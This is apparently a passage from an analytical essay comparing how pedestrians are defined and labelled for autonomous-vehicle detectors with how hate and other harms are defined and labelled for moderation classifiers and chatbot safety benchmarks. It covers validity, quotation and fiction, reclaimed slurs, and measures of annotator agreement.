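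Height involves choices too. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes count, and note that a wheelchair user's sitting height may matter more than their standing height. But once someone has written down these choices, all that remains is to measure the person with a tape measure.

Jacobs and Wallach then separate reliability, whether repeated measurement gives similar results, from construct validity, whether the results mean what people take them to mean. Validity comes in degrees, and they divide it into seven aspects, which the questions below apply to the two classifiers.

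| Aspect of validity | Pedestrian detector | Hate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the boxes look right? | Do the flagged posts look hateful? |
| Content | Does the class include wheelchair users? | Which understanding of hate do the labels follow, and do they cover polite hostility? |
| Convergent | Do detections agree with a separate, validated sensor? | Do scores agree with a separate, validated measure of hate? |
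| Discriminant | Does the detector respond to people, or to zebra crossings? | Does the classifier respond to hate, or to swearing? |
| Predictive | Do the detected objects go on to move like people? | Do targets of high-scoring posts report being harmed? |
| Hypothesis | Are there more detections near a school at closing time? | Do scores rise in periods when researchers have good reason to expect more hate? |
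| Consequential | Who gets hurt if a car relies on the detector? | Whose speech disappears if a platform relies on the classifier? |

The convergent row shows how the two differ. Lidar measures distance without relying on annotators, so its agreement with a camera is real evidence, whereas two hate classifiers may agree only because they learned from similar labels. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this problem, using COMPAS as their example, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers counted a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, even though arrests are a poor record of crimes.

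Reliability can mislead in a similar way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, as they are for most of AILuminate's ratings. A judge model that gives the same verdict each time it sees the same response is reliable, but it may be detecting rudeness rather than harm.

Content validity is especially hard to establish for a contested construct, because no single procedure can capture several conflicting understandings of it. Some social scientists therefore require agreement on one understanding before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical to state which understanding the measurement follows. They also distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to measure, and say that the second kind is about values even when people argue in mathematical terms. A moderation team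 can use a larger test set to measure whether a keyword list catches most slurs, but not to settle whether a polite argument for deporting a minority is hateful, because that is a question about values.

### Why "pedestrian" is also a social class

By treating pedestrians simply as bodies, the comparison so far has made their labels seem less dependent on rules than they are. Waymo's rules count a worker on a truck's flatbed as a pedestrian but not one in its cab, and the class of someone on a scooter depends on which rulebook the annotator follows. Although all these people are physically present, a change to the rulebook can change their labels, just as Xiaohongshu's change of policy changed the labels on its posts.

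"Pedestrian" therefore fits Searle's formula rather well, because a person counts as a pedestrian in the context of a road. Traffic law attaches rights and duties to that status, such as priority at a crossing. Searle observes that his dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown. Similarly, the dog could presumably see a person at the kerb but not see that the person has the right of way.

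Some harm categories depend partly on chemistry. Whether a set of instructions produces a nerve agent doesn't depend on what any moderator or society accepts. Physical and social facts therefore both matter in labeling for cars and in moderation. Even for nerve agents, policy writers still have to decide how much help is too much and whether a textbook's level of detail counts.

### Falling back on a purpose

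Defenders of the division can make a better argument. When the definition of "pedestrian" doesn't settle a case, engineers can consider its purpose, which almost everyone agrees is to avoid hitting people, whereas people disagree about the purpose of defining "hateful" when that definition leaves a case unsettled.

Haslanger distinguishes three ways of asking what something is. We can ask what people mean by the word (a conceptual inquiry), or which things they apply it to and whether those things have something in common (a descriptive one). We can also ask what purpose the concept should serve and define it to serve that purpose (an analytical one). Peng and colleagues took the analytical approach when they classed people on scooters as "riders" so that cars would brake earlier. Waymo's opposite choice needn't be a mistake, since a car can avoid a person under either label. The purpose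 of avoiding people also explains how the worker in the cab is labeled, since a car avoids the worker by avoiding the truck. And it gives us a reason to object when nuScenes drops wheelchair users from its scoring.

Haslanger adds that whether it is legitimate to redefine an everyday word depends partly on political questions: whether the goals are acceptable, what effects the change will have and whether the values behind it are justified. Few people would argue about these for "pedestrian", but they are much of what people argue about for "hateful". A platform might want to keep discussion civil, to spare people distress, or to protect every group's standing as equals. Suppose two friends greet each other with a slur for their own group. A rule for civility would probably forbid the greeting, while a rule against distress would allow it. A courteous essay arguing that the same group is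 unfit to vote would satisfy the civility rule but plainly violate a rule protecting equal standing. Someone has to choose between these aims before an annotator can label either text.

The reply is right about this central point, but it overstates how much "do not hit people" settles. That aim doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable or guarantee a good definition. Uber's engineers presumably shared it and still left out a goal for jaywalkers. A shared purpose lets engineers recognise such a gap as a mistake once someone points it out. If a hate policy omits caste, critics can call that a mistake only by appealing to an aim that its writers may not share. The purpose is also specific to driving. A city that counts pedestrians to plan its pavements might reasonably leave out people on scooters.

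People also agree about harm more than the reply implies. Hardly anyone objects to the aim of not helping people make chemical weapons, so annotators who disagree about a recipe can usually treat the disagreement as a question of chemistry and degree. The chemical weapons category is closer to "pedestrian" than to "hateful", although it is in the same taxonomy as hate. People with very different politics would also condemn some hateful texts, such as a call to kill everyone of a certain religion.

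An operator can further reduce the number of disputed cases by stating a narrow purpose. The company behind a homework helper for children might block every slur on a list, reclaimed or not, so its annotators would only need to check whether a listed slur appears. Haslanger accepts that an analytical definition involves some stipulation of this kind. The resulting labels correctly record which texts break the company's rule, but they may not match what anyone else considers hateful. This becomes a problem when another developer uses those labels, still under the name "hate", to train a classifier for adults who never agreed to the rule.

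## How to treat mannequins, quotations and fiction

Waymo tells its annotators not to label mannequins, statues, billboards, posters or reflections of people. Researchers still use this rule, and *CorrMem* (2026), a paper on getting segmentation models to follow written guidelines, reproduces it unchanged. The rule hardly seems to need defending, since none of these is a person.

Quotations and fiction can resemble harmful text the way a mannequin resembles a pedestrian. A newspaper that quotes a racist remark isn't making it, and a novelist who writes a murderer's threats isn't threatening anyone. A hate classifier that flags the newspaper makes much the same mistake as a car that brakes for a poster of a person. But the comparison fails for some harms, because a quotation or a story can do as much damage as the original.

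### Likenesses of people

*Vulnerable road user detection* (2019), a review of methods for detecting pedestrians and cyclists, lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements as sources of false detections. It suggests two checks. Software can reject detections that aren't on the ground, such as a face on a billboard high above the road. It can also compare successive frames, because a reflection in one may be missing from the next. A mannequin passes both, because it stands at ground level and stays in place, like someone waiting for a bus.

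Annotators may also be unable to tell a mannequin from a person. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) points out that public datasets usually lack the extra information that would help separate "real" pedestrians from other objects. An annotator with a single photograph may have to guess whether the figure in a shop doorway is a mannequin or a shop assistant. Waymo's annotators also skip anything they can't identify from the camera image, so a shop assistant standing very still could go unlabeled.

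Other datasets handle likenesses differently. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked the annotators of *CityPersons*, a set of pedestrian labels for street scenes from 27 cities, to search each image for "fake humans" and mark them as ignore regions. A detection in an ignore region counts neither for nor against the detector. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) gave depictions and reflections their own class in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*. They found that detectors often confused these with real pedestrians, with high confidence.

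The choice affects what a detector learns. In ordinary training, every unlabelled part of an image counts as background, so under Waymo's rule a detector learns to treat a poster of a woman like a tree or a wall. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped their detector from drawing background examples from ignore regions, so it didn't learn to treat the poster as either a person or background. On the older Caltech dataset, the same change cut their detector's miss rate from 12.7% to 11.4%. Those ignore regions were crowds and places where annotators couldn't tell whether anyone was there, so the gain may not apply to mannequins. Still, it suggests that under Waymo's rule, a detector that learns to dismiss very lifelike mannequins could become less sure of real people who stand still behind glass.

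Zhang and colleagues also exclude cyclists and seated people from the pedestrian detection score, much as nuScenes excludes wheelchair users. The score therefore treats a real woman sitting on a bench the same way as a poster of a woman.

### What the car does next

If a rulebook required annotators to label mannequins as pedestrians, the labels would be false but might be harmless. A mannequin in a shop window stays still a few metres from the traffic, so the car would treat it like a person waiting on the pavement and perhaps slow down a little. The benefit is that the detector would never have to distinguish mannequins from motionless people.

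The inclusive rule works less well for posters than for mannequins. If the bus ahead carries a life-size picture of a runner, a car that treats the picture as a pedestrian may brake hard in moving traffic and be hit from behind. A car with lidar could detect that the picture is flat, but a car that relies on a camera might not. An engineer could therefore reasonably count mannequins as pedestrians and exclude posters, though Waymo's rule groups the two together.

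How a system should treat mannequins also depends on whether a person is driving. Braun and colleagues note that a system that assists a human driver can get by with detecting about 90% of people, as long as it produces almost no false alarms. The driver can still see a person the system misses, but can do little about a car that suddenly brakes for an advertisement. A driverless car has no such backup, so its makers have more reason to accept some unnecessary caution around mannequins.

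The effect of a false detection also depends on the surroundings. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that false detections among a crowd of pedestrians disrupt automated driving less than unrelated, random ones. It separates boxes that are the wrong size or slightly misplaced from "ghost detections", which have no real pedestrian nearby. By this reasoning, a car that mistakes a mannequin for a person on a crowded shopping street will hardly behave differently, because it is already driving slowly. On an empty road at night, the same mistake could make it stop. A labelling rule can't easily allow for this, because it gives the mannequin the same label everywhere.

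Either rule for mannequins can be reasonable, and engineers can test which one leads to fewer collisions and less needless braking.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Rome is old" uses the word "Rome" to talk about a city, while "'Rome' has four letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Someone who writes "he called my neighbour a parasite" mentions an insult that somebody else used. A filter that searches for "parasite" flags both the original insult and the report of it, since both contain the word.

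Quotation and news reporting are the simplest kinds of mention. Counter-speech, which opposes hateful or false claims, often repeats a claim to reject it, as in "Anyone who says refugees are vermin should be ashamed." A speaker who reclaims a slur does use the word, but to express affection or pride instead of contempt. A satirist also uses hateful words, but expects readers to see that the view behind them is ridiculous. In fiction the words belong to a character, and the author may loathe what that character says.

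None of these framings guarantees that a text is harmless. People sometimes quote a racist speech because they agree with it, and a writer can write a whole novel to make readers despise a minority. An annotator who sees a poster only needs to notice that it is a picture, but an annotator who sees a quotation has to work out why somebody quoted it, and a single sentence may not be enough to tell. Even with AILuminate's exception for educational material, the annotator still has to decide whether a text is really educational.

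*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether classifiers make such distinctions. It contains 29 groups of short posts, 18 hateful and 11 not. The harmless groups include reclaimed slurs and denunciations that quote the hate they condemn. A classifier that merely reacts to certain words can do well on the hateful groups and fail on these, and a single accuracy figure would hide that failure. Google's Perspective wrongly flagged most of the denunciations.

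*XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), applied the same approach to chatbots. It has 250 safe prompts that a chatbot should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Some of the safe prompts use alarming words in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Others ask for private details about fictional characters, who have no real privacy to protect. Both test sets are now mainly of historical interest because the models originally tested are long out of date, but their method of pairing harmful texts with harmless lookalikes is still useful.

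In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the language models they tested confused use with mention in both hate speech and misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. This is encouraging for quotations, where the text usually contains some sign that the writer is repeating someone else, but a reclaimed slur may come with no such sign.

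### An audit of reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well moderation systems recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Nearly half came from Twitter and nearly half from DynaHate, a dataset whose contributors wrote examples to trick a classifier, so the posts are probably harder to classify than average. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. Chance and Chang used the majority label, which classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

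They tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. For comparison, they included Perspective and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). The general-purpose models were about two years old by then, and newer ones may do better.

The systems agreed poorly with the annotators. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, every system scored below zero except Llama 3, which scored 0.04. A program that labeled every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat this, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompts.

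The moderation systems did no better as a group than the general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, and these posts weren't requests. LlamaGuard 3 is a fairer test of a written definition, because Meta based its categories on MLCommons' list and its core definition of hate is the same as AILuminate's. Chance and Chang argue that members of a group who reclaim a slur don't demean anyone, so a faithful reading of that definition wouldn't flag their posts. LlamaGuard 3 still flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. Since the definition already allowed these posts, rewording it might not have helped much.

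ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of its input, so Chance and Chang could test a change of wording directly. Its hate policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. (F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts that a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed.) The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the statement made ShieldGemma more lenient in general but no better at telling the two apart. However, the average fell by 0.07 more for reclaimed posts, which suggests that the statement did help ShieldGemma separate them slightly, while increasing the risk of missing real abuse.

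Longer prompts that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The annotators were instructed to suppose that the author belonged to the group in question, and only the longer prompts gave the models this information. Some of the disagreement under the basic prompt may therefore come from people and models making different assumptions about the author, and some of the improvement may come from the added information about the author rather than from the definitions.

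An annotator has the same difficulty with the figure in the shop doorway, because the deciding fact isn't in the input. A car's cameras can capture the figure from a different angle a moment later, but rereading a post gives a classifier no new information. A platform could use the author's other posts to guess their race or sexuality, but many users would reasonably object to that. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity makes no difference and sending the others to human reviewers. For hate speech this could mean a lot of reviewing, and reviewers who see only the post will have the same problem.

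### Recipes in novels

A poster of a person can't be injured, no matter how realistic it is, but a working recipe for a poison gas still works when a character in a thriller reads it aloud. Even if the author disapproves of the character and every reader knows the story is invented, anyone who copies the steps has the same instructions a manual would have given them.

Quotation and fiction affect some harms more than others because texts do harm in different ways. An insult or a threat does harm largely through what the speaker is doing with the words, and quoting it or putting it in a story can change that. False advice does harm when readers believe it, so the framing helps if it makes them doubt the advice. Instructions and private facts do harm because readers can act on them, whoever seems to be speaking.

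| Harm | Asserted | Quoted | In fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful insult | Harmful | Usually harmless in a report or rebuttal, harmful if the writer repeats it with approval | Usually harmless from a character, harmful if the whole story demeans the group |
| Threat | Harmful if it concerns a real person | Usually harmless in a news report | Harmless between characters, but still a threat if someone sends the story to the person it describes |
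| False medical advice | Harmful if readers follow it | Mostly harmless beside a correction | Less harmful, though some readers may believe it |
| Damaging falsehood about a real person | Harmful | Often still harmful, because repetition spreads it | Harmful if readers recognise the person and believe it |
| A private person's home address | Harmful | Equally harmful | Equally harmful if the address is real |
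| Working instructions for a weapon | Harmful | Equally harmful | Equally harmful |

For the last two rows, a moderator can take the passage out of the story and ask whether it would be dangerous by itself. The same test would work very badly for the first row, because it would condemn any novel with a convincing bigot in it. Policy writers have to decide category by category, since exempting all fiction would let the recipe through and ignoring fictional framing would block the novel. AILuminate sensibly puts its exception for stories inside the definition of hate.

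Even within a category, a fictional setting is weak evidence that a technical passage is harmless, because most thrillers don't contain working recipes. A novelist only has to convince readers that the character knows some chemistry. Annotators who aren't chemists may give this evidence too much weight, because instructions sound less dangerous when an eccentric professor is giving them. A labelling team could avoid this by having an expert assess the technical passage without the story around it, while other annotators judge the rest.

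A mannequin that has fallen off a lorry into the road is a little like a weapons recipe in a novel. It isn't a pedestrian, but a car that hits it at speed may crash. A car that brakes for any solid object will avoid it anyway, whereas a weapons policy that excludes fiction has no such fallback unless its writers add one.

Unlike a rule about mannequins, a general exemption for fiction would also be open to abuse, because people do ask chatbots for harmful information in the form of a story. Refusing every dark story would fail the many people who only want a story. A chatbot writing a new scene can often include the character, the laboratory and the sense of danger while leaving out the quantities and steps that would make the recipe work. A platform that receives a finished text has fewer options, and may have to choose between removing the passage and leaving it up.

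## Why annotators disagree

Suppose one annotator labels a figure in a shop doorway a pedestrian and another leaves it unlabelled. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. The photograph may be too dark to show whether the figure is a person or a mannequin. Or both may see a shop assistant but disagree about whether the rules cover people indoors. The labels look the same in all three cases, but a better camera would help only in the second.

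### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Pedestrian labels | Harm labels | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator overlooks a child between two cars | An annotator judges the user's prompt instead of the chatbot's reply | Review and clearer instructions |
| Missing information | The figure is a few blurred pixels at the end of the street | The annotator sees one message without the conversation around it | A better sensor, or more context |
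| Gap in the rule | A person sits on a stationary bicycle at a red light | The policy bans offensive language, and a lesson quotes some | A new rule |
| Difference of value or experience | Clear examples are hard to find | A post asks why there is no white history month | Nothing short of a decision about whose view counts |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly divide disagreement over safety labels into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. For operational failures, they recommend better training and quality control; for policy ambiguity, clearer wording; and for value pluralism, deliberation about how to include different perspectives. Their categories don't cover missing information, which matters more in images. *Ambiguous Annotations* distinguishes ambiguity caused by blur, distance or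 occlusion in the image from ambiguity in the class definitions.

Fixing one source of disagreement can expose another. *Ambiguous Annotations* describes a widely used rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. The rule settles how to classify the person at the red light, but in some images the foot is hidden, and annotators who accept the rule then disagree about whether the foot is on the ground. With harm policies, a new rule is more likely to expose a difference of values. Deciding whether a lesson may quote offensive language means weighing the offence against the lesson, and annotators who disliked the decision could still apply it. Oesterling and colleagues note that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry for this reason.

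### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be misleading when a class is rare, as hate speech is on most platforms. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 posts:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

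Two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 posts, but 85 of those 90 were posts that neither flagged. At least one annotator flagged each of the other 15, and they agreed on only 5 of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected if each annotator had handed out the same number of labels at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Each annotator flags one post in ten. By chance, they would both flag a post 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time and both pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time, so chance agreement, Pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had flagged half the posts and they had agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8. If each flags only one of 100 posts, and not the same one, they agree on 98% of the posts but kappa is just below zero.

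Kappa can also understate agreement. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and agreed on most of them. Kappa still fell to 0.000 on some samples because one annotator had given every item the same answer. If one annotator always answers "correct", the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of items the other calls correct, so kappa is zero.

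*Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one class dominates. For the 100 posts above, AC1 would be about 0.88. Statisticians disagree about which figure to trust. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa assumes annotators might have assigned any label at random, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are nearly all alike. For harm labels, kappa's lower figure seems more useful, since the rare class is the one the classifier has to find. But a kappa based on a handful of flagged posts is very uncertain, and publishing the full table of counts would let readers judge the agreement directly.

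Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two labels for the same item differ, and Dₑ is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set would differ. For the 100 posts, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.45, close to kappa. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains that alpha can also handle missing labels and ordered scales, where small disagreements can count less than large ones. Alpha therefore suits projects with many annotators, few of whom label everything.

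*Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) adapts this measure of agreement to bounding boxes, so that it reflects missed boxes and differences in size as well as class names. It gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. It also recalculates alpha with each annotator left out in turn. If alpha rises when someone is left out, that person disagrees with the group more than most do, but the rise doesn't show whether they are careless or are the only annotator who recognises a slur.

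### Attitudes and toxicity labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether annotators' opinions affect their labels. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism, and answered questionnaires about their politics and beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs.

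The strongest associations were for the prejudiced posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators' average ratings. Conservatives also gave lower racism ratings (−0.44), while people who believed that hate speech does serious harm gave higher ones (0.53).

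Annotators' beliefs mattered more than their identity. Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. Two racially balanced groups of annotators may therefore still produce very different labels if their opinions differ.

The scale measures whether someone denies racial inequality or resents minorities, and some of the posts express much the same views. People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist, which makes the large correlation less surprising. The result is good evidence of a difference in values because the posts are short and easy to understand, so clearer wording or more context would hardly change anyone's answer. A detailed policy could change the labels, but its author would first have to decide whether such views are racist.

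For the posts in African American English, the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism. Sap and colleagues suggest that people who don't speak the dialect may mistake some of its ordinary words for obscenities. If so, this disagreement comes partly from missing information, which an annotator who knows the dialect could supply.

In a second study, designed more like a typical labelling project, 173 people labelled 571 posts, with six annotators per post. The pattern for prejudiced posts was similar, though fewer associations were statistically significant. Both studies were conducted only in the United States, and the first used just a few hand-picked posts, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

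### Safety labels for chatbots

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more opinions on each item. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and had 123 people in the United States judge the chatbot's last reply in each. They balanced recruitment across age and ethnic groups, then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The annotators answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them marked the reply as unsafe. A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 annotators from India and the United States.

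Of the remaining ratings for the 350 conversations, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. In-house safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and the majority of annotators disagreed with them on 34%. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts write safety guidelines for a living, so they may have noticed problems that others missed, or they may have a stricter idea of safety.

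Comparisons of agreement between demographic groups depend on the measure. Among ethnic groups, Latine annotators agreed with one another most when measured by inter-rater reliability, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. White annotators agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Neither result shows which group was right or why its members agreed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from errors, poor task design and low-quality items.

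Oesterling and colleagues attempted this with the same 350 conversations. For each annotator, they trained a simple model to predict that person's labels from features of the text, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject. People can read the model's rules, for example that a reply is unsafe if two particular features occur together. They then compared each annotator's rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels.

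Some annotators called replies unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case, so both look like gaps in the rule.

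Some disagreements between groups of annotators may reflect different values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, annotators with college degrees objected to a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough, but those with less education did not.

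These findings show that slips, gaps and differences of value can all occur in one dataset, but not how much disagreement each causes. Oesterling and colleagues also say they used ratings from all 123 annotators, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo's team had rejected, which would make slips look more common. The rules also leave the reason for a rating unclear. An annotator who marks a polite reply to a racist as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may believe that politeness condones racism.

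Language models also give conflicting safety labels. Oesterling and colleagues compared five older models, including GPT-4o, on chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair's labels conflicted on between 10% and 20% of the replies. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so some of these conflicts may also come from gaps in the labeling rules.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study of borderline requests to a chatbot. A language model rewrote existing test prompts at 11 levels of harm, and Li and colleagues selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people then rated every prompt from 0 to 100 according to their own values. They disagreed, for example, about a question on which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

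Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as a mention of harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to combine. On these figures, a prompt's content matters far more than who is judging it, even though the study concentrated on cases likely to divide people.

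Values may account for more than a few per cent of disagreement, because questionnaires measure them crudely and analysing a trait on its own shows only whether people who have it give higher or lower ratings overall. Two people can have the same average rating even if one gives higher ratings on drugs and the other on privacy. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and it could come from unmeasured values, inattention, or different ideas of what a rating of 60 means.

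The same trait can also raise harm ratings for some content and lower them for other content. Liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings in this study, but Sap and colleagues found that they rated prejudiced posts as more racist. Recruiting more liberals could therefore make labels stricter for one harm category and more lenient for another.

The wording of the question also affects whether annotators agree. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety labels for generated images, white annotators showed a larger gap than other annotators between their ratings of harm to themselves and harm to other people. A labelling policy that asks only whether an image is "harmful" leaves each annotator to decide which of these kinds of harm to rate.

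### One policy or many views

Developers can try to reduce differences between annotators or record them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. In the prescriptive approach, developers train annotators to apply one written policy, whether or not they agree with it. In the descriptive approach, developers ask annotators for their own opinions, as in a survey.

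They illustrated the contrast by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, all labelling the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. They reported agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

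| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. The figures imply that every group split its labels roughly 80 to 20, so a change in how often annotators used each label can't explain the difference. This suggests that a harm policy of a sentence or two may do little to make annotators consistent. The result doesn't show that the guidelines resolved disagreement about hate. Annotators could have kept their own opinions while applying the guidelines, and they might have agreed just as much when applying a bad policy.

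The case for prescriptive labelling is that a platform enforcing a written policy needs labels that follow it. Every disagreement then means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines need work. Outsiders can also read and challenge a written policy, which they can't do with assumptions in annotators' heads. But somebody has to choose the policy, and people with less influence may have no say. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Even guidelines that long leave some cases to annotators' judgement, and annotators can bring biases to the cases that the guidelines cover.

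Descriptive labelling preserves disagreements that a majority vote would hide. If a third of the people a joke targets find it hateful, a platform may want to know that even if it decides to leave the joke up. The labels can also show how many users would accept a classifier's decision. But this kind of labelling needs a representative sample, which can mean dozens or hundreds of annotators for each post, and many datasets have only a few. Without a correct answer, it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, so disagreement between annotators, as measured by a low kappa, can't show that anyone did poor work.

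Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. They object to datasets built without choosing one, because the labels then neither follow a single policy nor represent any population's views. A platform could use both at different stages, surveying opinions before it writes its policy and training annotators to apply the policy afterwards. It would still have to decide whose view counts, using the survey to inform its decision.

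Some projects let local annotators interpret a common standard. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark covering several Asian countries, annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply encourages or enables harm within the legal and social context of their own country. They consult written standards for borderline cases and can answer "unsure". These annotators bring local knowledge that a central team would lack. But the Singapore group had nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers, too few to show how opinion divides within either community.

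### What divides pedestrian annotators

Annotators labelling pedestrians probably disagree about whether something is a person mainly because information is missing, and about which class a visible person belongs to mainly because the rule has gaps. Differences in values seem to matter little for either question. The evidence for this is suggestive, but thinner than the evidence about toxicity.

The best evidence that missing information causes disagreement comes from *Ambiguous Annotations*, which scored people in the EuroCity Persons dataset for how much annotators would disagree. A score of 0 means that everyone gives the same definite answer, and 1 means an even split or that nobody can tell. Scores tended to be higher for people who were more heavily occluded, and the share of people who were more than 80% hidden peaked at a score of about 0.79. But the dataset didn't record individual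 annotators' answers, so a model estimated them. The question was also whether the figure was a human being, which leaves out most disputes about class definitions, such as whether a cyclist with one foot on the ground counts as a pedestrian.

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled the age, sex and skin tone of people in street scenes. They set minimum sizes for the bounding boxes, citing earlier evidence that annotators disagree more about small images. Age, sex and skin tone are harder to judge than whether someone is a pedestrian, but more pixels should help with both.

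Practitioners more often blame the rules. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) attributes disagreement to subjective judgement, ambiguous guidelines and inconsistent interpretation, and one of its interviewees described annotators judging objects by distance or shape. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues thought unambiguous rules were impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Interviews may overstate the importance of rules, since rules are something a project manager can change, unlike an image with too few pixels to show a face.

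The source of a disagreement can be hard to identify even for a single image. *Label Convergence* (2024), a study of conflicting labels in object detection, shows two annotators dividing a pair of cupboards into boxes differently. Its explanations for such conflicts include image quality, mistakes, ambiguous guidelines and the annotators' skill, none of which is a difference of values.

Annotators can agree closely on road scenes. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles filmed by traffic cameras, reports a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.86 for vehicle classes. That is well above the 0.20 for personal opinions about hateful posts, but not far above the 0.78 that Röttger's team achieved with detailed guidelines. The comparison is rough because the 0.86 is for vehicles rather than pedestrians, and the annotators started from existing boxes, which may have made their answers more alike.

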